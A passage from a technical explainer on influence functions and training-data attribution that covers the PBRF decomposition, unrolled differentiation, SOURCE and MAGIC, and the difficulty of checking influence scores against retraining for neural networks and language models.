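Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the disagreement into five parts by starting from cold-start retraining and changing one thing at a time until they reach the influence function as computed in practice. They call three of the parts "gaps", because each reflects a change in the quantity being estimated, and they call the other two "errors".

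The **warm-start gap** is the difference between the results of cold-start and warm-start retraining. The results are the same if the loss has a single minimum, as the derivation of the influence function assumes. But a network with more parameters than training examples can usually fit the data in many ways, and the solution it reaches depends on the parameters it starts from.

Even in a model with two parameters, the effect of retraining without an example can depend on where retraining starts. Suppose a model predicts $\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2$ and has two training examples, the input (1, 0) with true value 1 and the input (1, 1) with true value 2. Training with squared error fits both exactly, at $\theta=(1,1)$. Suppose we then remove the second example and measure the model's prediction for its input. Retraining from (0, 0) changes only $\theta_1$, because the remaining example has $x_2=0$.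 The parameters end at (1, 0), and the prediction falls from 2 to 1. If retraining starts from (1, 1) instead, the prediction stays at 2, because the model already fits the remaining example and its parameters don't change.

The removal effect is therefore −1 from a cold start and 0 from a warm start. The influence function also gives 0, because an example that the model fits exactly has zero loss gradient. The influence function describes what would happen if the trained model continued training without the example, rather than if it had been trained without the example from the start.

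The **proximity gap** comes from damping. The influence formula needs an invertible Hessian, but a network's loss is nearly flat in many directions and curves downwards in some. Adding a large enough constant $\lambda$ to the Hessian's diagonal fixes both problems. In a direction where the average loss has positive curvature $c$, damping multiplies the estimated parameter change by $c/(c+\lambda)$. With $\lambda=0.001$, the value Bae and colleagues used in most of their experiments, a direction with curvature 0.1 keeps 99% of its estimated change, while one with curvature 0.0001 keeps 9%.

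Damping has the same effect on the formula as adding $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\hat\theta\|^2$ to the retraining objective, where $\hat\theta$ is the trained parameters. The estimate then corresponds to retraining from a warm start with a penalty for moving away from the trained model. Weight decay instead pulls the parameters towards zero. The damping constant can also distort comparisons between methods. Koh and Liang found one algorithm for applying the inverse Hessian more accurate than another, but Bae and colleagues traced the difference to software that gave the two algorithms different damping.

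The **non-convergence gap** arises because training usually stops before the loss reaches a minimum, either to save compute or to avoid overfitting. Retraining results then include the effect of extra training, as in Basu and colleagues' ImageNet check. Bae and colleagues consider the extra training a nuisance and argue that influence functions may be more useful than retraining because they exclude its effect. They define what the influence estimate corresponds to by replacing the training loss with an objective that the unfinished model already minimises.

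The **linearisation error** is the familiar error from treating a curve as a straight line.

The **solver error** arises because nobody can store and invert the full Hessian of a large network. Researchers instead use algorithms that approximate the inverse's effect on one vector at a time. One common choice, LiSSA, sums a series and stops early, which also adds some damping.

### The proximal Bregman response function

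The first three differences lead to the objective that Bae and colleagues consider the real target of influence functions. Write $o_j(\theta)$ for the network's output on example $j$, and $\delta$ for the amount of example $i$'s loss to take away, where $\delta=1/n$ means full removal. The proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF, is

$$\theta_{\text{PBRF}}(\delta)=\arg\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n D_j\big(o_j(\theta),o_j(\hat\theta)\big)\;-\;\delta\,L(z_i,\theta)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\hat\theta\|^2.$$

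The sum of $D_j$ terms keeps the network's predictions on the training data close to what they were. $D_j$ is a Bregman divergence, the gap between the loss at the new output and a straight-line estimate of it from the old output:

$$D_j(o,\hat o)=L_j(o)-L_j(\hat o)-\nabla L_j(\hat o)^\top(o-\hat o).$$

For squared error, this is the squared distance between the new and old predictions, so it doesn't depend on the true values. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, it measures how far the predicted probabilities have moved. The effect is like retraining on the model's own predictions instead of the original labels.

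Subtracting $\delta L(z_i,\theta)$ means that a higher loss on example $i$ lowers the objective, which pushes the parameters away from their trained values. The $\lambda$ term, the damping penalty, keeps them close to those values.

The unfinished five-point regression shows how this removes the effect of extra training. Training to completion without one of the points at (1, 1) changed $\theta$ by −0.073, but only −0.023 of this came from removing the point. Without damping, the PBRF changes $\theta$ by −0.022, and the influence function predicts −0.021.

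The PBRF can still capture changes that linear extrapolation misses. If training on the five points finishes, removing the distant point (6, 0) gives a PBRF value of $\theta=1$, the same as retraining. The influence function gives $\theta=0.19$ because the point's leverage is 0.9.

### Why damped Gauss-Newton influence approximates it

At $\delta=0$, the trained parameters $\hat\theta$ minimise the PBRF objective whether or not training has finished. The divergences and the damping penalty are all zero at $\hat\theta$ and, for a loss that is convex in the network's outputs, can't be negative anywhere. For a small $\delta$, the solution stays close to $\hat\theta$, so one can replace each term with its simplest approximation near $\hat\theta$.

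Let $J_j$ be the matrix of slopes of the outputs with respect to the parameters, and $H_j$ the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. A small parameter change $\Delta=\theta-\hat\theta$ moves the outputs by about $J_j\Delta$, and the divergence grows as half the square of that movement, weighted by $H_j$. The objective becomes

$$\tfrac12\Delta^\top G\,\Delta-\delta\,g_i^\top\Delta+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\Delta\|^2+\text{constant},\qquad G=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n J_j^\top H_jJ_j,$$

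where $g_i$ is the gradient of example $i$'s loss. Setting the slope with respect to $\Delta$ to zero gives

$$\Delta=\delta\,(G+\lambda I)^{-1}g_i.$$

This is the influence function with two changes: damping, and the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ in place of the Hessian.

The Hessian of a network's loss is the sum of two parts. The first comes from the curvature of the loss as a function of the outputs, and the second comes from the curvature of the outputs as functions of the parameters. The Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ keeps only the first part. The second can be negative. For example, if a model with one parameter outputs $\theta^2$ and the true value is 1, its squared error at $\theta=0.5$ has a second derivative of −1, which is the sum of 2 from the first part and −3 from the second. The second part is proportional to the slope of the loss with respect to the output, so it is zero for examples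 that the model fits perfectly.

$G$ can therefore be a poor approximation to the curvature of the training loss. For the PBRF's objective, it is exact at the trained parameters, because each divergence has zero slope at the old outputs. Researchers adopted $G$ mainly for a different reason, which is that it never has negative curvature.

### The decomposition in numbers

Bae and colleagues trained each network on the full dataset, picked 20 training examples at random and removed them one at a time. For each removal, they ran every version of retraining in the sequence. The cold start used the original network's initialisation, followed the original batch order for the length of the original training, and then continued for half as long again. The other versions started from the trained parameters and ran for half the original number of epochs.

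Each difference is the average distance between the outputs of two networks on the training data. In the table, a multilayer perceptron is a plain network of fully connected layers, an autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input, and a Transformer is the kind of network used in today's language models.

| Model and data | Warm-start gap | Proximity gap | Non-convergence gap | Linearisation error | Solver error |
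|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Multilayer perceptron, clothing | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, digits | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| ResNet-20, digits | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Transformer, news text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

In all these networks, the three gaps are much larger than the two errors. The Transformer's non-convergence gap is the largest, probably because the model trained for only ten epochs.

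The small errors are only weak evidence that the straight-line estimate is accurate, because the table gives absolute distances. Deleting one random example may barely change the PBRF parameters, in which case the estimate would be close to them even if it got the change wrong by half. The warm-start gap may overstate the effect of deletion, because it includes any difference between two long training runs. It might be almost as large if both runs had kept the example.

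Correlations avoid the problem of scale. Bae and colleagues compared the influence function's predicted changes in test loss with three kinds of measured change, for networks trained on a tenth of the handwritten digits:

| Network | Cold start | Warm start | PBRF | PBRF, rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
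| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

The first three columns of numbers are Pearson correlations, which a few large effects can dominate. LeNet's rank correlation with the PBRF is only 0.52, so its influence scores match the largest effects fairly well but rank the rest much less accurately.

Bae and colleagues also varied the settings of a multilayer perceptron. More weight decay shrank every part of the disagreement, in line with Basu and colleagues' results on digits. Wider networks had smaller linearisation errors, but depth had no strong effect, which contradicts the earlier finding. More damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors, but it did so by moving the calculation's target further from retraining, which widened the proximity gap.

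### How much can 20 deletions show?

A correlation across 20 deletions is imprecise. With 20 independent pairs, two unrelated quantities will have a correlation between −0.44 and 0.44 about 95% of the time. For ResNet-20, the usual 95% interval is −0.37 to 0.51 around the cold-start correlation of 0.09, and 0.57 to 0.92 around the PBRF correlation of 0.81. The difference between the two targets is therefore probably real, but the cold-start figures give little indication of how poor the agreement is.

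It is safer to read the −0.55 for the multilayer perceptron as no correlation than as a negative one. The matching rank correlation is 0.01, which suggests that a few extreme points produced the negative value. An appendix table gives −0.10 for what appears to be the same comparison, and a plot in the published version gives 0.03 for a multilayer perceptron.

Another experiment by Bae and colleagues suggests that much of the disagreement between influence estimates and warm-start retraining came from not controlling for the effect of longer training. They trained the network further both on the full dataset and on the dataset with one example removed, then took the difference, which cancels most of that effect. For four multilayer perceptrons, the correlation with influence estimates rose from 0.24 to 0.52 on concrete strength, 0.44 to 0.92 on the energy use of buildings, 0.21 to 0.73 on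 digits and 0.05 to 0.69 on clothing.

For a single test input, subtracting one control run shifts every measured effect by the same amount, which can't change a correlation. The improvement therefore suggests that the correlations combine several test inputs, each with its own shift from longer training. If so, they use more than 20 pairs, but pairs that share a deletion aren't independent, so they add less precision than the same number of independent pairs would.

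The control doesn't explain why influence estimates fail to match cold-start retraining. Mlodozeniec and colleagues offer a rival explanation, that leave-one-out results are too noisy to reveal the agreement. Such noise would scatter the correlations around zero. The PBRF would avoid most of it by starting at the trained parameters and staying near them, which could be part of why influence estimates match the PBRF better.

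Averaging over many cold starts would help separate the two explanations. The averages should agree with the influence estimates if noise is the main problem, and should still disagree if the warm-start gap is. In the two-parameter example above, the cold-start effect is −1 for any initial value of $\theta_1$, and its average is −1 whenever the initial $\theta_2$ averages zero. The influence function gives 0 every time, so averaging over more cold starts would make the disagreement clearer.

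### Influence that fades

In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) examined the assumptions behind influence functions and concluded that convexity matters less than it seems. If the Hessian is invertible, then for any small change in an example's weight there is a nearby set of parameters at which the reweighted loss has the same gradient that the original loss had at the end of training. The influence function gives the direction towards those parameters, even if training stopped early.

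An invertible Hessian can still be hard to work with. In one of their image networks, regularisation added curvature of about 0.0001, while the most negative curvature was about −5. Damping would have to exceed 5 to make the curvature positive in every direction. Their alternative is to hold the parameters fixed in nearly flat directions and calculate influence only in those with the strongest curvature.

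A more serious problem is that retraining is not guaranteed to reach the nearby solution. Unrolled differentiation follows the training steps instead, but its first-order estimate is no longer reliable once the original and re-weighted training runs are far apart. Schioppa and colleagues prove an upper limit on the distance between the runs that grows exponentially with the sum of the learning rates (step sizes) used so far.

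Such a limit can be far too pessimistic, so they measured the distance. They gave 16 training examples extra weight in a BERT model learning to classify the sentiment of film reviews, and in a ResNet learning to classify photographs. They kept batch order and all other random choices fixed. The distance did grow exponentially, quickly at first and then more slowly. In the slower phase for BERT, the growth rate was between 30 and 130 per unit of summed learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.00002, which is common for fine-tuning BERT, the distance would double about every 270 to 1,160 steps.

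They then tested how long the predictions stay accurate. Starting from a partly trained model, they slightly reduced the weight of one of 32 training examples, continued training and recorded the change in loss on 16 test examples after each step. For BERT, influence scores predicted these changes well over the first few steps, but the correlation soon fell and then stayed around zero. For the ResNet, the correlation started lower and also fell.

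Fixing the random choices does not settle the dispute over noise, because a tiny change in one weight can still grow exponentially and alter the final model much as a new seed would. Removing an example then has a definite effect for each seed, but a derivative can't predict it. Averaging over seeds might give a predictable effect, though this would not be the effect on any particular model.

Schioppa and colleagues conclude that researchers should not test influence functions against retraining from scratch. They see influence functions as predictions about a limited amount of further training. Bae and colleagues' damping penalty leads to a similar view, since the penalty, like stopping early, keeps parameters close to where they started.

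Schioppa and colleagues used the short-term view to correct mistakes with at most 50 steps of fine-tuning. They found the 50 training examples that most supported a wrong prediction, changed their labels to the right answer and trained on them. For BERT, this worked much better than relabelling random examples from the same class. For the ResNet, it raised the success rate by only 2% on average.

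### Is the PBRF the right question?

Bae and colleagues argue that influence functions are not inherently fragile, because they accurately estimate a different quantity from the one people assumed. They propose judging influence estimates against the PBRF, and say that most uses don't need exact leave-one-out effects. As evidence, they gave random labels to a tenth of a set of handwritten digits and ranked the images by how much removing each one would affect the loss on that same image. Checking the top 20% by PBRF score found more than 80% of the mislabelled images, and influence functions performed similarly.

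The PBRF is well suited to testing algorithms, such as faster ways to apply the inverse Hessian, because it doesn't vary with the seed. Noise from retraining would hide small improvements. But Bae and colleagues built damping, the warm start and unfinished training into the PBRF, so close agreement with it shows only that the linearisation and solver errors are small, not that the PBRF is worth estimating.

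The PBRF's relevance depends on why someone wants to measure importance. Making a trained model do worse on an example differs from never training on it, because the model may have used the example early on to learn something that later examples reinforced. A small change at the end of training won't undo that. In the two-parameter model, the second example is the only reason $\theta_2$ is 1, yet the PBRF gives it no importance. This is a poor answer for a data owner who wants to know whether the model benefited from their work, or for a developer deciding what to leave out of the next training run. Someone looking for suspicious labels may not need the exact effect of removal.

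Researchers still treat the PBRF in different ways. Choi and colleagues tested their group corrections against it instead of retraining, while Sindlinger and colleagues still define the goal as the leave-one-out effect. Sindlinger and colleagues cite Bae and colleagues as evidence that the standard fixes for a network's Hessian move the estimate away from that goal. In their tests on language models, they first retrain without a chosen set of data to verify that the model learned a particular fact or grammatical pattern from it. They then check whether influence scores identify that data.

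## Does differentiating through the whole training run restore the agreement?

An influence function uses only the finished model, so it can't include what an example contributed early in training. Unrolled differentiation differentiates through every training step with respect to the example's weight. It doesn't require a unique minimum, an invertible Hessian or finished training. Because it follows a run that starts and stops where cold-start retraining does, the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps don't arise. But estimating the effect of removing the example still requires extrapolating linearly from the derivative, and over thousands of steps the effect of a change in weight can be far from linear.

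### The derivative of a training run

In stochastic gradient descent, each step moves the parameters against the gradient of the current batch. With training weights, step $t$ is

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta_t\sum_{j\in B_t}w_j\nabla L(z_j,\theta_t),$$

where $B_t$ is the batch and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate. Let $r_t$ be the derivative of $\theta_t$ with respect to $w_i$, which researchers call the response. The weight affects the next parameters directly if example $i$ is in the batch, and indirectly through $\theta_t$. Differentiating both at full weight gives

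$$r_{t+1}=(I-\eta_tH_t)\,r_t-\eta_t\,\mathbb{1}[i\in B_t]\,g_i(\theta_t),$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the batch's loss and the indicator $\mathbb{1}[i\in B_t]$ is 1 when the batch contains example $i$ and 0 otherwise. The response starts at zero, because the initial parameters don't depend on the weight, and stays there until the example first appears. Each appearance adds a push against the example's gradient. Every later step multiplies the response by $I-\eta_tH_t$, which shrinks it in directions of positive curvature (if the learning rate is not too large), enlarges it where the curvature is negative and leaves it alone in flat directions. After $T$ steps, the weight derivative of the measurement is $\nabla m(\theta_T)^\top r_T$.

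We can do two steps by hand for the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, with squared error, all five numbers in every batch, a learning rate of 0.05 and a start at $\theta=0$. Each step halves the distance to the mean, so $\theta$ goes from 0 to 2 and then to 3. The response to the weight of the 10 follows

$$r_{t+1}=0.5\,r_t+0.1\,(10-\theta_t).$$

The first step gives $r_1=0+0.1\times10=1$, and the second gives $r_2=0.5\times1+0.1\times8=1.3$. Without the 10, two steps end at $\theta=1.6$ instead of 3, so the removal effect is −1.4, whereas linear extrapolation predicts −1.3. With more steps, the response settles at 1.2, the value from the influence function. In general, once the parameters and the response stop changing, the recursion reduces to $r=-H^{-1}g_i$.

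The recursion also accounts for the order of the data. Suppose a model starts at 0 and trains on the numbers 4 and 10, one at a time, with a learning rate of 0.25, so that each step moves $\theta$ halfway to the current number. The response to the 10 is 4 when it comes last. When it comes first, the response is 5 after that step, and the step towards the 4 halves it to 2.5. An influence function does not depend on the order. Linear extrapolation is exact for both orders because the loss is quadratic and the weight of the 10 enters only one step. In the example with five numbers, the weight entered both steps, which made the final $\theta$ a curved function of the weight.

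The recursion has to match the optimiser used in training. Most language models train with AdamW, which keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient and uses them to set the size of each step. Removing an example changes these averages too, so its effect can reach the parameters several steps later. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that existing methods apply the plain gradient-descent formula even to models trained with AdamW. They derived a version that tracks the averages and tested it by leaving an example out of a single training step. For GPT-2 on WikiText-2 with a learning rate of 0.0001, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects rose from 0.37 to 0.73.

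### SOURCE: a few segments instead of every step

Computing the derivative directly requires storing the parameters from every step, which can be infeasible for a large model. Some researchers have therefore unrolled only the last epoch. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, proposed a less demanding method called SOURCE. It divides the run into a few segments and assumes that the gradients and Hessians within each segment come from a fixed distribution. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes that SOURCE also treats the gradients and Hessians in a segment as independent. Under these assumptions, a few saved models are enough to estimate the averages. Bae and colleagues used six.

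A simplified case shows how this relates to influence functions. Suppose that the example is in every batch, and that the curvature $c$ and the example's gradient $g$ in one direction stay constant for $K$ steps. The recursion then becomes a geometric series, and a response that starts at zero reaches

$$r_K=-\frac{g}{c}\Big(1-(1-\eta c)^K\Big).$$

The first factor is the influence function, and the bracket is the fraction of it that the run reaches. With a learning rate of 0.1 and 1,000 steps, the fraction is almost 100% for a curvature of 0.1 but only 1% for a curvature of 0.0001. Damping similarly shrinks the estimate in flat directions, but the researcher has to pick the damping constant, whereas here the learning rate and number of steps set the amount of shrinkage.

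Segments can also represent separate stages of training. If a model trains on one dataset and then on another, an influence function computed on the combined data assumes that the final parameters are optimal for both. That assumption can fail because networks forget earlier data. SOURCE can carry the response from the end of the first stage through the second. Bae and colleagues report that it predicted the results of retraining without groups of examples better than earlier methods, especially for models with unfinished or multi-stage training. They averaged the retrained results over 5 to 100 runs for each subset, so this is evidence about expected effects, not effects on one particular model.

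### Influence functions as a long-run limit

The response for the five numbers converged to the influence function because their loss is a simple bowl. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a similar result for losses with many minima. If a run of stochastic gradient descent converges to a local minimum, then under their assumptions the response approaches

$$-H^{+}g_i+\text{a component in the flat directions of } H,$$

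where $H^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which inverts the Hessian only in directions where the loss curves. Moving along a flat direction doesn't change the training loss to second order, so nothing pulls that component towards a fixed value, and it generally depends on the whole history of the run. If the run instead converges to a saddle point, which is a minimum in some directions and a maximum in others, the response should grow without limit.

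The proof assumes that the gradients and curvature are bounded and change smoothly, and that the parameters and response stay bounded. The learning rate must shrink towards zero slowly enough for its sum to be infinite but fast enough for the sum of its squares to be finite, as $1/t$ does. The Hessian may have zero curvature in some directions, but its nonzero curvatures can't be arbitrarily small. At every minimum, the example's gradient must have no component in these flat directions, or the response would diverge. Training in very small steps must also converge fast enough once it is near the minima. These conditions are much weaker than convexity, but the ones about curvature are hard to check for a large network.

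Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested the theorem on a network that predicts the strength of concrete. The correlation between the changes predicted by unrolled differentiation and by influence functions rose to about 90% late in training and was higher with smaller learning rates. The measurement's gradient also had only a tiny component in the flat directions, so omitting that component made little difference.

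That may not hold for a network that fits every training example exactly. The influence function is then zero for every example, so any lasting effect of an example's weight must lie in the flat directions that the influence function leaves out. The theorem also compares two derivatives with each other, and both can mispredict the effect of removing an example even if they agree perfectly.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues give a second argument that doesn't involve training steps. They suppose that training draws the final parameters from a Boltzmann distribution, which gives parameters with lower loss higher probability and concentrates on those with the lowest loss as its temperature falls. They look for the small shift of the parameters that best maps the full-data distribution to the one with an example slightly down-weighted. At low temperature, the influence function gives this shift, up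 to errors that shrink with the square of the change in weight. They assume that the example's loss is the same at every global minimum, which excludes cases where the example determines which of several equally good solutions training reaches.

A Boltzmann distribution also gives the weight derivative without a Hessian. If the probability of $\theta$ is proportional to $\exp(-\beta\sum_jw_jL(z_j,\theta))$, where $\beta$ is the inverse of the temperature, then differentiating the average measurement gives

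$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[m]}{\partial w_i}=-\beta\,\operatorname{Cov}\big(m(\theta),L(z_i,\theta)\big).$$

Up-weighting an example raises the measurement if the measurement tends to be high where the example's loss is low. For the five numbers, $\theta$ varies around 4 with a variance of $1/(10\beta)$, and its covariance with the squared error on the 10 is $-1.2/\beta$. The derivative is $-\beta$ times this covariance, so it is again 1.2 at any temperature.

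Bayesian influence functions use this relation. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) introduces a local version for individual trained networks, which estimates influence by sampling parameters using small random batches of data. The paper reports that this method matches the best classical influence functions and that the compute it needs grows more slowly with model size. Its advantage is largest when scoring only a few inputs, because it avoids the initial work of approximating the Hessian. The result is still a derivative at full weight, so predicting the effect of removing an example requires the same extrapolation.

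### MAGIC: computing the derivative exactly

The forward recursion tracks one response per training example, and each response is as large as the model, so it is impractical for 50,000 examples. MAGIC, the method of Ilyas and Engstrom, works backwards from one measurement and computes the derivatives for all the training examples in a single pass. Together these derivatives form a metagradient, which is the gradient of a measurement of the trained model with respect to a choice made before training, here the weights on the training examples.

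For plain gradient descent, the backward pass starts with the measurement's gradient at the final parameters, $a_T=\nabla m(\theta_T)$. Working backward, at each step $t$ it adds $-\eta_t\,a_{t+1}^\top g_i(\theta_t)$ to the score of every example in the batch and then computes $a_t=(I-\eta_tH_t)\,a_{t+1}$. In the two-step example, the last step contributes 0.8 to the score of the 10 and the first contributes 0.5, for the same total of 1.3 as before. MAGIC saves only a few training states and recomputes the rest as needed.

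Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random subsets of the training data and retraining with all other random choices fixed. With 1% of CIFAR-10 removed, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96 for a ResNet-9 image classifier, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, the correlation was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the losses themselves accurately, whereas the earlier methods' predictions were so far off in size that Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to fit on the same plots.

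The earlier methods were TRAK, which compresses gradients by random projection, and EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian with a factored matrix. Part of their shortfall probably comes from the test, which targets one particular training run, whereas Ilyas and Engstrom regard such methods as predicting average behaviour across runs. Even a method that predicted the average effects perfectly would score below 1, and the experiment doesn't measure how far below. The Gemma test also covers only fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

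*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* repeated the CIFAR-10 test with ten seeds and a different training recipe. The correlation was 0.91 with 1% of the data removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. For a language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on short children's stories, it was above 0.99 in both cases. The CIFAR-10 networks trained for 2,000 steps, compared with 600 in Ilyas and Engstrom's test, while the language model was fine-tuned for only 256 steps at a very low learning rate. These results are consistent with linear extrapolation working best when training changes the model only slightly, though the recipes also differ in other ways.

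### The cost of many test inputs

MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for each test input, and each pass takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For one CIFAR-10 image, the pass takes about 15 minutes on a single processor, and Ilyas and Engstrom report that TRAK and EK-FAC take 20 to 100 times as long. But the running time of those two methods hardly grows with the number of test inputs, while MAGIC would take about five days for 500 test images.

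*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* reduces this computation by combining test inputs. Differentiation is linear, so a backward pass that starts from a weighted sum of test gradients returns the same weighted sum of their scores. The method runs a limited number of these passes and estimates each test input's scores from the resulting sums. It uses an additional forward pass for each sum to determine how to combine them.

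Using fewer passes greatly reduces accuracy. With 50 passes for 500 CIFAR-10 images, the best method reached a rank correlation of 0.34, compared with 0.91 for a separate pass per image. With 100 passes, it reached 0.45. The results on the children's stories were similar, at 0.39 and 0.55.

Choosing the mixtures is difficult because scores vary greatly in size between test inputs. On CIFAR-10, the total size of an image's scores varied by a factor of several hundred million, and a quarter of the images accounted for 99.2% of the sum of squared scores. One of the two proposed methods minimises total squared error, so it concentrates on those images. With 500 passes for 1,000 images, its overall error was below 1%, but its average error per image was 45%. The other method weights the images more equally, so it better predicts the effects of removal on a typical image. The size of an image's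 gradient predicts the size of its scores almost perfectly, so one can tell in advance which images will dominate.

### When an exact slope gives the wrong answer

An exact derivative predicts removal only if the slope stays fairly constant as the weight changes. Suppose that a measurement depends on an example's weight as

$$f(w)=w+0.05\sin(40\pi w).$$

The curve is a straight line with small ripples that never move it by more than 0.05. Removing the example changes the measurement by exactly −1. But the slope at $w=1$ is 7.3, because that point is on a steep part of a ripple. Linear extrapolation therefore predicts a change of −7.3, and computing the slope more precisely doesn't reduce the error.

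Ilyas and Engstrom therefore restrict MAGIC to smooth training algorithms, in which a small change in the weights causes only a small change in the slope. They acknowledge that many standard training recipes are not smooth and that adapting them can take work. Adam and AdamW, for example, divide by the square root of the average squared gradient, and the slope of a square root grows without limit near zero. Adding a small constant under the root limits the slope, and a constant of $10^{-6}$ keeps it from exceeding 500. Another option is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but the scores then leave out the effect of the data in those steps.

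Unrolled differentiation can disagree with retraining even when the prediction varies smoothly near full weight. In the earlier two-parameter model, cold-start retraining without the second example lowers the prediction for its input from 2 to 1. If training runs long enough, any positive weight on that example leads to a prediction of 2, so the slope at full weight is practically zero. Unrolled differentiation includes the whole run from the cold start but still predicts no effect, because the prediction changes only close to weight 0.

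### Long runs

According to Deng and colleagues, the error of unrolled estimates depends mainly on the learning rate and the number of remaining steps. Each step adds some error by approximating a nonlinear update as linear, and later steps carry that error forward. For a small image network trained on handwritten digits, lowering the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.00001 raised the rank correlation from 0.09 to 0.79. The method they build on also approximates the Hessian at every step, so some of the remaining error may come from that approximation rather than from extrapolation.

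Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, applied MAGIC to language models that learned arithmetic from scratch. The training data mixed web text with synthetic sums, and the test problems required adding and then multiplying, an order that never appeared in training. In a model with 86 million parameters, the gradient that MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. At that rate, a number that starts at 1 exceeds the single-precision range after about 20,000 steps. The run had 30,518 steps, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed.

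Limiting the size of the gradient during the backward pass prevented the overflow, but the scores were then no longer the exact derivative. Their rank correlation with retraining was 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another. Each figure comes from only 12 removed subsets, so neither differs reliably from zero, although a moderate correlation is also possible.

MAGIC worked much better over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues trained a larger model, with 152 million parameters, for another 100 steps from each of four stages of learning. They then removed random 1% subsets of the new data and repeated those 100 steps. The median rank correlation was 0.99 at three of the stages and 0.86 at the stage when the model was just starting to solve the test problems. A method that takes much less compute, multiplying each training gradient by the test gradient at the start of the stretch,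 gave correlations of 0.21 or less.

In the smaller model, the agreement disappeared in longer runs. With 256 blocks of text per step, the correlation was between 0.57 and 0.94 over 100 steps, 0.28 over 200 and −0.08 over 400. Smaller batches also reduced it, but those runs had more steps, so the two causes are hard to separate. The scores also depended on the constant under AdamW's square root. With no constant, even short runs gave infinite or undefined scores, while a constant of $10^{-6}$ gave a correlation of 0.96. Lee and colleagues found no setting of the constant that both let the model learn arithmetic and kept the scores stable over a full run. They planned to test SOURCE, but it exceeded their 24-hour limit while processing its first segment.

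Even accurate scores applied only to the run they came from. When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimisers, the rank correlations between runs were below 0.1. One could still estimate the expected effect by averaging scores over many runs. If the scores from two seeds have a correlation of 0.08, the highest that Lee and colleagues report, the average would need roughly 50 runs to reach a correlation of 0.9 with the true expected score.

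Whole categories of data gave more consistent results. The training data included worked examples, with solutions written in the same format as the test problems. Across runs, these were overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful 5% of blocks. Their average score was close to zero, so adding up their scores would suggest little effect from removing them all. But when Lee and colleagues removed every worked example and trained for eight epochs, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with an average of 148 after removing the same number of random blocks. The scores covered only 100 steps and measured loss instead of accuracy, so this isn't a direct test of MAGIC, but it shows that a derivative over a short stretch of training may reveal little about the effect of removing an entire source of data.

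## What happens when language models are retrained to test influence scores?

Ilyas and Engstrom could compare MAGIC with retraining on Gemma-2B because they only fine-tuned the model. The same test would take far too much computation for pretraining, in which a model learns from scratch on a large collection of text. Even a small pretraining set of 5.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words) contains about 146 million sentences, so leaving out each one in turn would take 146 million training runs. Removing one sentence would also change the model so little that the variation between runs would hide the effect. The linear datamodeling score needs fewer runs, but Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) point out in *DATE-LM* that it still takes hundreds of retrainings, which they consider infeasible for larger models.

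Researchers have therefore turned to coarser experiments. Some remove all the data with a given property, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact, and check whether influence scores identify that data. Others remove the examples that a method ranks highest, retrain the model, and check whether its behaviour changes.

### What each method does with curvature

An influence function multiplies an example's gradient by the inverse Hessian. For a model with 356 million parameters, the Hessian has more than $10^{17}$ entries, so every practical method replaces it with something smaller.

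Gradient similarity (GradSim) scores a training example by how closely its gradient aligns with the gradient of the test input's loss, and it does not use curvature.

TrackStar estimates curvature by averaging $gg^\top$ over the training examples, where $g$ is an example's gradient. It gives less weight to directions where these gradients tend to be large, and also to directions that dominate the test inputs' gradients. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that a matrix of this kind approximates the Hessian only loosely, because it uses the gradients for the words that actually appear in the training text.

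K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, approximates the Gauss-Newton matrix. It ignores interactions between layers and then simplifies each layer's block of the matrix. A layer multiplies its input $a$ by a matrix of weights. If $d$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the result, the gradient for the weights consists of every product of an entry of $a$ and an entry of $d$. K-FAC treats $a$ and $d$ as independent, so the average of a product becomes a product of averages:

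$$G_\ell=\mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top\otimes dd^\top\big]\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}[aa^\top]\otimes\mathbb{E}[dd^\top].$$

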